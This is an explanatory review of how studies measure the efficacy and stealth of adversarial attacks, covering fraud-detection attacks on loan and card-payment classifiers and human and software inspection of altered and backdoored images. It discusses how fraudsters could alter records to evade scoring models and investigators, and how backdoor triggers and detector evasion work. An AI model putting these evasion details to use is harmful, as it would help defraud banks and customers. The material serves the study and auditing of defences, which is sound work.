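In the bottom row, investigators check neither field, yet a change to the unimportant one counts four times as much, which is odd for a measure of stealth. Cartella and colleagues chose this weighting to steer the attack away from changes that barely move the risk score. That makes sense for guiding a search, but it makes the distance depend on efficacy as well as stealth. An unchecked field with v equal to 1 has a weight of zero, so the attack could change it by any amount without adding to the distance.

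The weights also do not record how often investigators check a field. The researchers marked each field only as checked or not, so a field that investigators open in nearly every case has the same mark as one they open in half. They based the marks on their own assumption that an investigator would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields, including the purpose of the loan and the amount. They report no interviews with investigators or logs of their work.

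The attacks also had to obey some rules. They had to produce values of the right type, since 87% of the values HopSkipJump generated without this rule were unrealistic. In the last experiment they could not touch four fields that the researchers judged an applicant could not edit, such as age and credit history. The researchers then counted how many checked fields each attack had altered across all the applications:

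| Attack | Ordinary norm | Weighted distance | Weighted distance, four fields locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The success rate was 100% in every cell. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 64%" is Boundary's drop from 592 to 214. The reductions for the other two attacks were about 16%, and ZOO's was 4% with the four fields locked. ZOO with an ordinary norm altered fewer checked fields than Boundary did with the weighted distance. On these figures, the choice of attack mattered more than the choice of distance.

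The model had caught 82 bad applications in the test set. If the counts cover all of them, the Boundary attack went from altering about seven of the ten checked fields per application to altering fewer than three, while the ZOO attack altered about two throughout.

The number of altered fields is an easy measure to understand, but one altered field can be enough to reveal a fraud. In an example from the paper, ZOO changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues call such examples highly imperceptible. In the dataset's codes, though, the change replaces an account holding less than 200 marks with no checking account, which a bank may be able to check against its own records.

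### From 100% to 13.6%

For the live test, the Sony team built a substitute model, used it to alter fraudulent transactions, and submitted 44 of them to the production system. The system gave 35 of the altered transactions (80%) a lower risk score than the originals. It automatically accepted six of the 44 (13.6%). The team could not describe the system or the transactions for confidentiality reasons.

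Part of the fall from 100% to 13.6% probably comes from attacking a model that the attacker can't see. On German Credit, the attacks could query the model they had to fool until they succeeded. In the live test, they had to rely on the substitute, and an altered record that scores just below the substitute's threshold can easily score above the real model's. The gap between the 80% and the 13.6% fits this explanation, since most of the alterations moved the score in the right direction but not far enough. Cartella and colleagues planned to aim for a lower threshold in later tests.

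But the two figures also come from different fraud problems, with different data and probably different models, so the difference between them is hard to interpret. Attacks can transfer much better than this. Fok and colleagues altered card payments to fool one model, and 34 of the 36 that succeeded also fooled a second model of a quite different type. They had trained both models on the same dataset, which presumably helped. The production figure is also imprecise, because six successes in 44 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 27%. The paper doesn't report how many of the 44 originals the system would have accepted unaltered.

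Cartella and colleagues report no test in which an investigator saw an altered record. The six accepted transactions were never reviewed by an investigator, so they are evidence only of efficacy. Stealth would have mattered for the other 38 if the system passed them to investigators, but the paper doesn't report what happened to them. If investigators had reviewed all 38 and cleared ten, the fraudster would have got 16 of 44 transactions through, or 36%. To attribute those ten clearances to the alterations, the auditor would also need to know how often the same investigators clear unaltered frauds.

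### Counting the attacker's cost and gain

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that imperceptibility is worth measuring in payment fraud. They imagine a fraudster sending $200 from an Android phone, and argue that it is unclear whether changing the amount to $201, or the phone to an iPhone, would be imperceptible. They also argue that the answer might not matter, because a fraudster who can raise the payment to $2,000 and still evade the software will do so, however large the change looks.

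They propose to measure what the attack costs and earns. The cost c(x, x′) is what the attacker must spend to turn the original record x into x′. It is zero only if nothing changes, and it may differ by direction, since raising a value can be harder than lowering it. In their experiments, the total is the sum of the prices of the separate changes. The gain g is what a successful attack brings in, and the *utility* is the difference:

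u = g − c

An audit can then define success in two ways, both of which require the altered record to fool the classifier. Under a cost limit, the alteration must also cost no more than a fixed budget ε. Under a utility limit, it must leave a profit of at least τ. If the alteration doesn't affect the gain g, the utility limit gives each record its own budget, g − τ. For example, an attacker who wants at least $50 from a $200 fraud can spend up to $150 on the alteration.

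Kireev and colleagues tested this on IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 600,000 online payments. They let the attacker change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, roughly the price of a card on American darknet markets at the time. The gain was the amount of the payment. Here is how the rules would work on an invented payment with a risk score of 0.80 and the threshold of 0.5 that they used:

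| Changes | Cost | New score | Utility if the payment is $200 | Utility if it is $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | 0.70 | attack fails | attack fails |
| Device and email | $0.30 | 0.56 | attack fails | attack fails |
| Card | $20.00 | 0.45 | $180.00 | −$5.00 |
| All three | $20.30 | 0.30 | $179.70 | −$5.30 |

Under a fixed budget of $30, an auditor would count the card change as a success for both payments. With a utility limit of zero, it counts only for the $200 payment, because the change costs $20 and the other payment is worth only $15. The paper's search program changes one field at a time, choosing the one that lowers the score most per dollar. In this example, it would start with the device and end up making all three changes, which would cost 30 cents more than necessary. On the real data, its solutions cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, though the median attack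 cost the minimum.

With a $10 budget, the attacks succeeded 45% of the time, averaged over three kinds of model. Because $10 is too little to buy a card, those attacks could change only the device type and email domain, which cost well under a dollar. With a $30 budget, the success rate was 57%. The average profit from a successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. The most profitable target was a neural network that the attacker could fool almost every time.

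The dollar figures depend on assumed prices and probably overstate the attacker's profit, because a thief who buys goods to resell rarely recovers their full value. Profit per successful attack also doesn't measure how many attacks succeed, so an auditor should report it alongside the success rate. The success rate alone can rank attacks wrongly. If 10 of 100 attempts earn $1,000 each, the fraudster makes $10,000, while 50 successes at $50 each earn only $2,500 despite the higher success rate.

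Accounting for utility can also change which defence looks best. Kireev and colleagues retrained models on altered records, a standard defence, using either a fixed budget for the alterations or one that grew with the attacker's gain. On a dataset of home loans, some models trained with the fixed budget were more profitable to attack than before retraining. Training with the gain-based budget reduced both the attacker's profit and the success rate.

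### What the price of a change leaves out

The objection to imperceptibility seems right about distance from the original payment, since an investigator looking at a $201 payment has no $200 version to compare it with. It doesn't apply to plausibility, because an auditor can ask investigators whether they would flag a $2,000 payment from this customer's account.

The price an attacker pays for a change is a poor guide to how suspicious it looks to an investigator. Switching to a new device costs ten cents, but it could prompt an investigator to call a customer who has paid from the same phone for three years. An expensive new card might look ordinary. According to *SR-Fraud* (2026), which describes a detection system built on a language model, real fraudulent payments are often plausible one at a time and become recognisable only when someone compares them with the user's history. Neither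 the prices that Kireev's team used nor the weights in the Sony study depend on that history. Adding up prices also ignores combinations. A new device, a new email address and a new card on the same day may be much more suspicious together than the three changes would suggest separately.

Kireev and colleagues do leave room for human review. They suggest that the attacker could estimate the chance of detection and subtract the expected loss from the gain. If q is the probability that someone stops the payment after the software accepts it, the utility becomes

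u = g − qg − c

For the $200 payment with a $20 card, a q of 25% lowers the profit from $180 to $130, and the attack loses money only when q exceeds 90%. This is a sensible way to combine cost and stealth in one calculation. But q depends on how many payments people review and what they notice, so an auditor who measures attacks by cost still needs human judgements. The paper's experiments do not include q.

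### Card-fraud attacks since 2025

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) do not consider stealth against human investigators. They argue that investigators see only the few payments the software ranks as most suspicious, so an attacker who gets past the software has already succeeded. Their attacker also has no original payment to stay close to, because a fraudster with a stolen card chooses the amount and other details freely. The distances used in the earlier studies therefore cannot be calculated.

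The attack, FRAUD-RLA, learns by trial and error which details the software accepts. It can set some fields, see but not change others, and cannot see the rest, such as the card's past spending. The researchers averaged its success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, including failures. This is a better measure for payments than the success rate of a finished attack, because each trial is a real fraud with a card that the bank may block.

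The tests used simulated payments, the European card data and artificial clusters of points. In the simulation, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a neural network caught almost the same share of ordinary frauds, 82% and 81%, but they differed widely under attack. When the attacker couldn't see the payment history of either the customer or the shop, 97% of the first 4,000 frauds got past the neural network and 28% got past the random forest. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so not all of the 28% can be credited to the attack.

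Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their datasets between fraudulent and honest payments. They say this does not directly affect their attack, but it does affect the classifier and its threshold, so the success rates may not carry over to a system tuned for rare fraud.

The paper's case for ignoring investigators is sound for payments that the software accepts and nobody sees, but weaker for failed attempts. When the attacker controlled every field in the simulation, only 15% of the first 300 frauds got past the random forest. The other 255 are the kind that the software passes to investigators, who might notice a pattern and have the card blocked or the rules changed long before the attack reached its 75% average over 4,000 attempts. The experiments don't include investigators. The attacker learns at once whether each payment went through, and the paper leaves slower feedback involving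 people to future work.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, focus on whether altered records are possible. They ran the same attack with the same budget in two ways on models trained on Lending Club loans. When they let the attack run freely and then discarded the impossible records, an average of 3.7 altered records fooled the model. When they enforced the rules for possible records during the search and locked the fields that a borrower can't edit, the average was 2,832.3. The first method made the model look nearly invulnerable, much as the wrong threshold had in the Sony team's first test.

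On the IEEE-CIS payments, enforcing valid values raised the number of usable attacks, and locking fields lowered it. Zeng and colleagues say that manually reviewing every payment is too expensive, so firms rely on classifiers. They measure lost accuracy and valid records that fool the model, but not how an investigator would judge those records.

Fok and colleagues call their alterations subtle but did not test whether people would notice them. Their attack cut a model's recall from 92% to 56% by moving each field by about 2.2. In the one payment they print, the time shifts by 2.2 seconds and the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53, and neither change would look suspicious. But the other 28 fields, labelled V1 to V28, also move by 2.2, and they are anonymised mixtures of the original data. An investigator could not judge whether −1.26 is a believable value for V14, and the researchers cannot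 convert it back into purchase details.

The same dataset appears in experiments by Lunghi and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues. Researchers can use it to measure efficacy, but investigators taking part in a test would need readable records and the customer's earlier payments. The simulator that Lunghi and colleagues used would be a better starting point for such a test, because its fields keep their meaning and each payment belongs to a customer with a history.

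## People inspecting altered images: what 30,000 judgements showed

None of the loan and payment studies asked a credit officer or a fraud investigator to judge an altered record. Images are easier to test on people, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Hide and Seek* that very few attack papers had used human evaluators, although most claimed or assumed that nobody would notice the changes. They reran 20 published attacks and collected 30,369 judgements of the resulting images from computer science students.

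### The attacks and the three inspection conditions

Ten of the attacks were *evasion attacks*, which, like those in the earlier sections, alter an input to fool a finished classifier. The other ten were *backdoor attacks*, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier while someone is building it, often by slipping altered images into the training data. The classifier learns to link a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square in the corner, to a label the attacker chose. It still works normally on images without the trigger.

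Some attacks spread faint noise over the whole image, and those that needed a perturbation budget generally had one of 8/255. Others paste in a patch, such as a watermark. A third group transforms the entire picture, for example by tinting or slightly warping it. Liu and colleagues ran every attack on six datasets: the larger photographs of ImageNet, the thumbnails of CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and three collections of digits.

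Each student received a questionnaire with 20 items, in one of three conditions:

- **Side by side.** The student saw an original next to its altered version and said whether the two looked identical. In about a tenth of the pairs they really were identical.
- **Reference images only.** The page opened with three unaltered images from the same dataset. The student then marked 20 other images as benign or suspicious, without seeing the originals of any of them.
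- **Neither.** The student marked 20 images as benign or suspicious with nothing to compare them to.

The first condition simulates a dataset owner checking for tampering. Most operators' situations are closer to the other two conditions, because a content moderator or border guard rarely has the original image for comparison.

Liu and colleagues measured only stealth. They don't report how often each attack fooled a classifier, so nobody can work out a joint success rate from their results.

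### Detection rates, false alarms and d′

| Condition | Judgements | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 9,991 | 75.9% | 5.23% | not comparable |
| Reference images only | 10,209 | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.46 |
| Neither | 10,169 | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.18 |

Students without reference images caught more altered images than students with them, though Liu and colleagues had expected the group without references to do worst. Based on these results, the team rejects other researchers' suggestion that altered images would easily escape people who don't know the dataset. It acknowledges that the students without references flagged images more aggressively and made more false alarms.

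The paper doesn't calculate d′, which takes false alarms into account. With reference images, d′ is z(62.2%) − z(12.46%), or 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46. With neither, it is 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18. The students without references caught more altered images because they flagged more images of both kinds, but they were worse at telling altered images from unaltered ones. If they had kept their d′ of 1.18 but flagged only 12.46% of the unaltered images, they would have caught about 51% of the altered ones. So the claim about unfamiliar reviewers may well be right for an organisation that has to pay for false alarms.

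The formula doesn't suit the side-by-side condition, where students looked for any difference between two images rather than judging whether a single image was suspicious. The questions differed, so the fall from 75.9% to 62.2% can't be attributed entirely to the missing original.

The difference of 0.28 between the two d′ values is probably not due to chance. If a tenth of the images were unaltered in these conditions too, its margin of error would be about 0.14, or somewhat more because each student judged 20 images. Pooling is a bigger worry, because the rates combine six datasets and 23 versions of the attacks, and a d′ calculated from pooled rates is not the average of the separate values. For example, reviewers might flag 80% of altered photographs and 5% of unaltered ones (a d′ of 2.49), but half of all digits whether altered or not (a d′ of 0). With equal numbers of photographs and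 digits, the pooled d′ would be 0.98, while the average would be 1.24.

The digits in MNIST-M sit on patches of colour photographs and look strange even before they are altered. Students flagged 30.3% of the unaltered ones when they had references and 48.8% when they didn't. For ImageNet, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5.5% in all three conditions. The higher flagging rate without references may therefore be mostly a reaction to small, odd-looking images, and we shouldn't assume that people reviewing clear photographs behave the same way. A breakdown of detection rates by dataset for the students without references would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give one.

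Pooling also hides differences between attacks. WaNet, a backdoor attack that warps the image slightly, was the stealthiest in both of the last two conditions. Its detection rate nearly doubled, from 17.8% with references to 32.6% without. Measured against the pooled false-alarm rates, though, its d′ was about 0.23 in one condition and 0.27 in the other, so by this measure students could barely tell its images from unaltered ones in either condition.

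### What people noticed

Patches were the easiest to spot. Students caught 92.7% of them when shown the original alongside and 89.0% with only reference images, so having the original made little difference. Patches are conspicuous partly by design, since the classifier has to learn them as a strong visual feature.

Evasion attacks that use noise did better, but students still caught 62.0% of the altered images side by side and 49.4% with reference images. Liu and colleagues conclude that a budget of 8/255 is too large to go unnoticed. This is the usual budget in image research, so claims of guaranteed stealth that rely on it are probably too strong. Backdoor attacks that use noise were easier to catch, at 70% to 80%, because the classifier needs stronger noise to learn from.

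The visibility of an alteration also depended on the picture. Noise was harder to see in a busy photograph than against a plain background such as a blue sky, and small patches were harder to find on the larger ImageNet pictures. A norm budget doesn't account for these differences, and the team's other image metrics also gave similar scores across the six datasets.

The students took a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs and 66 seconds for 20 single images with references, or three to five seconds per item. Operators with more time might catch more.

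### A photo filter that was obvious only beside the original

One of the backdoor attacks uses Instagram's Nashville filter as its trigger. The filter changes the colours of the whole picture, and students noticed the difference 98.6% of the time when the original was beside it. In the other two conditions, they flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered images.

Students also flagged 12% to 24% of unaltered images, so some of those flags would have come without the filter. The filter's d′ is between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on which detection rate belongs to which condition. Students could therefore tell filtered images from unaltered ones to some extent, but they didn't flag most of the filtered images.

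This is good evidence that an altered image can be plausible without being close to the original. The filter makes one of the largest changes in the study, but people see filtered photographs every day, so a tinted picture gives them little reason for suspicion unless they have seen the original. An auditor who capped the distance from the original would never test this attack, although it would get past many operators who have no original to compare it with.

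### The students and the failed crowdworker trial

Liu and colleagues chose senior and graduate computer science students at their own three institutions because they thought these students resembled the system administrators and machine learning users who might inspect data. That choice seems reasonable for studying people who check training sets. The results are less informative about radiologists or passport officers, who know the images far better but may never have heard of an adversarial example. The students also knew they were looking for tampering, and in at least the side-by-side test, altered images were far more common than they would be in real review.

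The team had first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It bought 200 side-by-side questionnaires at $0.50 each from workers with approval rates above 95%. Each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. The workers called about half of each kind "different", so their d′ was roughly zero on questions that anyone paying attention could answer. Liu and colleagues abandoned the trial because of its cost and the poor quality of the data.

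Without those check questions, the team might have taken the workers' answers for evidence of stealth. People who click at random produce a detection rate of 50%, which can look like the result of a fairly stealthy attack.

### How well PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS predict detection

Liu and colleagues also scored the altered images with 24 proxy metrics. Three of these appear throughout research on image attacks:

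- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is based on the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes in pixel value. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, it equals 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared error), in decibels. If every pixel changes by 8, the error is 64 and the PSNR is about 30. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and gives 1 if they are identical.
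- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. A lower value means that the images are more alike.

The team ranked the 23 attack versions by each metric and by detection rate, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives absolute values because a larger change went with more detection in every case.

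| | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, side by side | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All attacks, reference images only | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All attacks, neither | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Noise attacks, reference images only | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Noise attacks, neither | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With all the attacks included, the metrics predicted detection well only when the reviewer could see the original. That makes sense, because all three metrics compare the altered image with its original, which most operators can't do. The weaker figures are imprecise because there were only 23 attack versions. A correlation of 0.48, for example, is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.75.

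Image similarity metrics can mislead about what people notice. The photo filter had a PSNR of 12.6 and an SSIM of 0.72, while a backdoor attack that stamps a conspicuous square on the picture scored 19.0 and 0.87 and did slightly better on LPIPS. The square was therefore the smaller change by all three metrics, but students working without the original caught it about 99% of the time and caught the filter in little more than a third of cases.

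For attacks that add noise, the metrics kept most of their usefulness when reviewers couldn't see the original, because people can see that an image is grainy without a comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that some metrics could replace a user study for such attacks. That seems fair for ranking the attacks, but a correlation doesn't establish what PSNR is high enough to pass, so someone still has to show images to people to set the cut-off.

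L∞, the norm most often used as a budget, did worst here. Its correlations with detection were only 0.05 and 0.04 for noise attacks, largely because most of these attacks had the same L∞ cap and used all of it, so L∞ varied little among them. Students found Carlini and Wagner's attack the hardest to spot side by side, yet it had a slightly larger L∞ than the crude one-step FGSM. Carlini and Wagner's attack concentrates its changes where they are needed, while FGSM alters nearly every pixel.

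### Images within the budget that people misread

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether two images must look alike if the norm of the difference between them is small. They recruited 399 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked them to label pictures. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw versions made to fool a classifier, and a third saw versions made to mislead people as well. The changes were about the same size for the last two groups.

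| Norm and images | Correct labels, unaltered | Made to fool the classifier | Made to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a team member used a photo editor to make each one look like a different digit while changing as few pixels as possible, about 4.5% on average. For the photographs, a program made both versions, and the size of the change was fixed. The program arranged the changes to keep SSIM high in one version and make it low in the other. Two images at the same distance from the original could therefore look very different to people, depending on where the changes fell.

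The budgets for the photographs were large. The L∞ budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, roughly three times the usual 8/255. The L2 budget of 6 allows a typical change of about 28/255 per value. Sharif and colleagues accept that a tighter threshold might ensure that images look alike, but warn that it might also stop the attacks from working.

Sharif and colleagues asked people only what each image showed, so their study provides little evidence about whether people would suspect an image had been altered. People who misread the edited digits were nearly as confident as those who saw the originals (4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47), so many of them may have suspected nothing. The experiment tests whether altered images keep their meaning, which Tramèr and colleagues later studied with digits. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that a study of whether airport screeners would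 notice a disguise, for example, would need to measure whether people can reliably tell altered images from unaltered ones.

The study also found failures in SSIM. A photograph of the actress Judi Dench and a version with her face swapped for that of the actor Daniel Craig had an SSIM of 0.95. The original photograph and a noisy copy scored 0.87, although both showed the same person. A picture of a horse scored 0.36 against a slightly rotated and shifted copy. An image that changes a person's identity can thus score much higher than one with a change that hardly anyone would mind.

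### Attacks made with diffusion models

Some newer attacks have no pixel budget. Many of them use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The attacker steers the generator towards a picture that the classifier gets wrong, hoping it will also look natural.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested three diffusion attacks and three that change an image's colours. The 346 participants each rated 50 unaltered and 50 altered photographs, one at a time and without a paired original, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

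| Attack | Method | Attack success rate | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

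Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to look for evidence that altered and unaltered images look alike. An ordinary significance test can't provide this evidence, because it may find no difference simply because the study is too small. An attack passes the equivalence test only if the data show that the gap between the two average ratings is smaller than 0.2 points. All six attacks failed. Failing doesn't by itself prove that people can see the alterations, but the gaps were one to nearly three points on a four-point range, which leaves little doubt that they can.

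People rated ACA's pictures the second most believable among the attacks, although the pictures only vaguely resemble the originals. Participants who saw pictures from ACA or AdvPP also gave lower ratings to the unaltered photographs and took longer over the task. These attacks made people doubt real images, so an auditor who looked only at the ratings of altered images would miss part of their effect.

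Fazlija and colleagues say that an attack's success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how imperceptible it is, but their numbers look more like a trade-off. NCF fooled the classifier most often and was the most conspicuous, while AdvPP fooled it least often and was the least conspicuous. Across all six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and rating gap is 0.71. With so few attacks, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off at most.

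The participants were probably better than average at spotting alterations. To take part, they had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who failed two of six attention checks. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited remained. The screening prevents a repeat of the Mechanical Turk trial, but it also removes people who are bad at the task. When the researchers relaxed the pair test in one experiment and added seven people, the average rating of altered images changed only from −1.67 to −1.65.

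Proxy metrics matched human ratings poorly here too. The team compared 15 of them with the average human rating of each altered image, one attack at a time. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a newer metric based on a neural network, but its correlation was 0.46 for SemanticAdv and below 0.3 for the other five attacks. SSIM's correlation for SemanticAdv was only 0.07. These figures are lower than those in *Hide and Seek* partly because they concern single images instead of averages for whole attacks. Some images also had few ratings, fewer than two each on average for NCF. That can't explain the result for AdvPP, where images had about ten ratings each and the best metric's correlation was only 0.10.

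Another popular metric, the Fréchet distance, compares a set of altered images with a set of unaltered ones. By this metric, NCF was by far the most realistic attack, although people had rated it the least realistic. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Fréchet distance tends to be larger for smaller sets. NCF had produced roughly 2,700 successful images and AdvPP only about 240, so NCF's success rate may have improved its score.

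The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a cheap substitute for people. Scoring a full set of images cost at most $4.90, compared with about £215 for a human study. The model rated 96% of unaltered images as real and flagged about 90% of the altered ones from four of the attacks, but it flagged 61% of ACA's images and only 29% of AdvPP's. Newer models may do better, but GPT-4o was least reliable on the attacks that people found hardest, where auditors most need a good measurement.

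DiffAttack did much better in a later test. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that works through a generative model, and includes a study in which eight people judged single images as "original" or "modified". They called 57.0% of DiffAttack's images original, compared with 19.0% for the new attack and 11.5% and 19.2% for two attacks that alter pixels directly. Although 57.0% is above the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level, people could still tell DiffAttack's images from unaltered ones to some extent, since they called 91.5% of the unaltered images original. Their detection rate for DiffAttack was therefore 43.0% and their false-alarm rate 8.5%, which gives a d′ of 1.20, compared with 2.25 for the new attack.

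Eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers present the study only as a rough indication. The contrast with *SCOOTER* may also be due more to the classifier than to the reviewers. Fazlija and colleagues chose to attack a classifier that its developers had trained to resist small alterations, which forces an attack to make bigger ones. They suspect this is why some of their altered images looked worse than the examples in the original papers. A stealth score measured on one classifier may not hold for another, so auditors should show reviewers images made against the classifier they are auditing.

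## Software detectors and human inspectors: one image study and one voice study

An altered image that looks normal to a person can still fail before anyone sees it, because the website that receives it may compress the file and erase the alteration, or a software detector may find traces of tampering that people can't see. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested four attacks against both obstacles and also asked people to inspect the images. The compression test measures efficacy, and the other two measure stealth.

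### Four image attacks and three tests

Each attack altered photographs of cats until a classifier labeled them as dogs. The attacks have no access to the classifier's internals, so they submit one version of an image after another and use the returned confidence scores. Three of them, SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack, are common research baselines, and Panebianco and colleagues designed the fourth, ECLIPSE.

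For the compression test, the researchers saved the altered images as JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail, and measured how much confidence in "dog" fell. For the software test, they trained a separate detector against each attack, using features of the image's frequency spectrum, which records how much of the picture is made up of coarse patterns and how much of fine ones. They scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random altered image as more likely to be altered than a random original. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the human test, 127 people rated images from 0 ("not altered") to 3 (alteration "very much visible").

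| | ECLIPSE | SimBA | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost less than 0.3 of confidence after compression | 89.33% | 4.00% | 4.67% | 26.67% |
| Lost less than 0.05 | 18.67% | 2.00% | 1.33% | 15.33% |
| Software detector's AUC | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Software detector's detection rate | 1% | 26% | 47% | 91% |
| Human ratings of 0 or 1 | 62.55% | 27.23% | 82.34% | 8.94% |

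ECLIPSE did best on the compression test and against the software detectors, but people found SimBA-DCT's images the least visibly altered. SimBA-DCT mostly changes coarse patterns, which leaves a bright square in the frequency spectrum. The detector for SimBA-DCT caught nearly half of its images with no false alarms, although people rated them much like the originals. Which attack an auditor would judge stealthiest therefore depends on whether the auditor consults people or software.

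Accuracy would have been a poor measure of the detectors. The detector for ECLIPSE was 87% accurate but caught only 1% of the altered images. These figures imply that about 87% of the test images were unaltered, so a program that called every image unaltered would have been about as accurate.

An AUC of 0.50 also applies only to the detector that produced it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied images altered so heavily that people should no longer recognise them, although the classifier's output stays the same. Detectors that look for uncertainty in the classifier caught none of these images. Another detector, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of normal images, caught all of them, though Borji also found a way to evade it. A detector that doesn't use the frequency spectrum might likewise catch ECLIPSE's images easily.

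Some programs' results match human judgments more closely. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, GPT-4o's average ratings put six attacks in nearly the same order as the gaps in human ratings did (rank correlation 0.83). The main exception was DiffAttack, which GPT-4o rated the most obviously modified of the six and people placed fourth. An auditor therefore can't assume that software and people will either agree or disagree.

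### What the 89% figure counts

Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE achieved "adversarial success" in 89% of cases after compression, compared with 27% for Square Attack. These percentages count images that lost less than 0.3 of their confidence, whether or not they still fooled the classifier.

ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5. Suppose it stops at 0.52 and compression lowers the score to 0.24. The loss is 0.28, so the image counts towards the 89%, but the classifier may now give "cat" a score of 0.70. The median loss of 0.15 would also take the score below 0.5, to 0.37. The top label would then depend on whether the lost confidence goes to "cat" or spreads across other animals.

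On the stricter measure, 28 of ECLIPSE's 150 images (18.67%) and 23 of Square Attack's 150 (15.33%) have a loss below 0.05. This difference could easily be due to chance. The real success rate after compression is probably between 19% and 89%. The researchers could have removed this uncertainty by reporting how many compressed images the classifier still called dogs.

They also don't state how heavily they compressed the images. By contrast, *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* (2025), which alters photographs to stop AI models from working out where someone took them, gives results at JPEG quality settings of 95, 75 and 50, where a lower number means heavier compression. It reports little loss of protection even at 50.

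A low survival rate doesn't establish that compression protects a system. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which JPEG compression at quality 75 made a model more robust. Later researchers found that this protection shrinks considerably when the attack accounts for compression.

### Different images for different tests

Survey participants saw images with an L∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), while the compression and software tests used a budget of 0.1, so the table combines results for two sets of images. ECLIPSE's alterations would probably have been easier to see at 0.1, and fewer of them might have survived compression at 0.05. Nobody has yet shown that a single set of ECLIPSE images has all three properties, so an audit should measure every criterion on the same inputs.

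Even if the budgets had matched, the share of images that pass all three tests could not have been higher than the share that pass the hardest one. If passing the compression test means losing less than 0.05, at most 18.67% of ECLIPSE's images and 1.33% of SimBA-DCT's can pass all three, however well SimBA-DCT's images do with people.

The survey's 63% for ECLIPSE is also generous, because it includes ratings of 1 ("slightly visible"), given by people who had noticed something. The paper plots the ratings of unaltered images but doesn't give the percentages, so readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate or d′ precisely. The false-alarm rate matters because participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to every kind of image, including unaltered ones.

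Participants may also have been more alert than an ordinary operator. Before showing them any pictures, the researchers asked whether they knew what an adversarial example was. The researchers also included all four altered versions of each original they selected, so participants could compare several versions of the same picture. Most participants were probably under 30, since the team recruited them through a student mailing list and social media.

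### Blurring: better against software, worse with people

ECLIPSE estimates which image changes would raise the classifier's confidence in "dog", and blurs those estimates before using them. Panebianco and colleagues ran the attack without the blurring to find out what it contributed.

| | With blurring | Without blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Lost less than 0.3 of confidence after compression | 89.33% | 24.00% |
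| Lost less than 0.05 | 18.67% | 0.67% |
| Software detector's AUC | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Median requests to the classifier | 8,125 | 12,870 |

Blurring helped the attack survive compression and made it harder for the software to detect, but when people compared the two versions side by side, more than half said the blurred attack's alteration was more visible. The researchers say the blurred attack survives compression better because its changes are coarser, and JPEG is less likely to discard coarser changes. Such changes are presumably also easier to see.

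In the side-by-side comparison, ECLIPSE's version seems always to have been on the left, so any habit of choosing the left image would have counted against it. Swapping the sides at random would have removed this problem.

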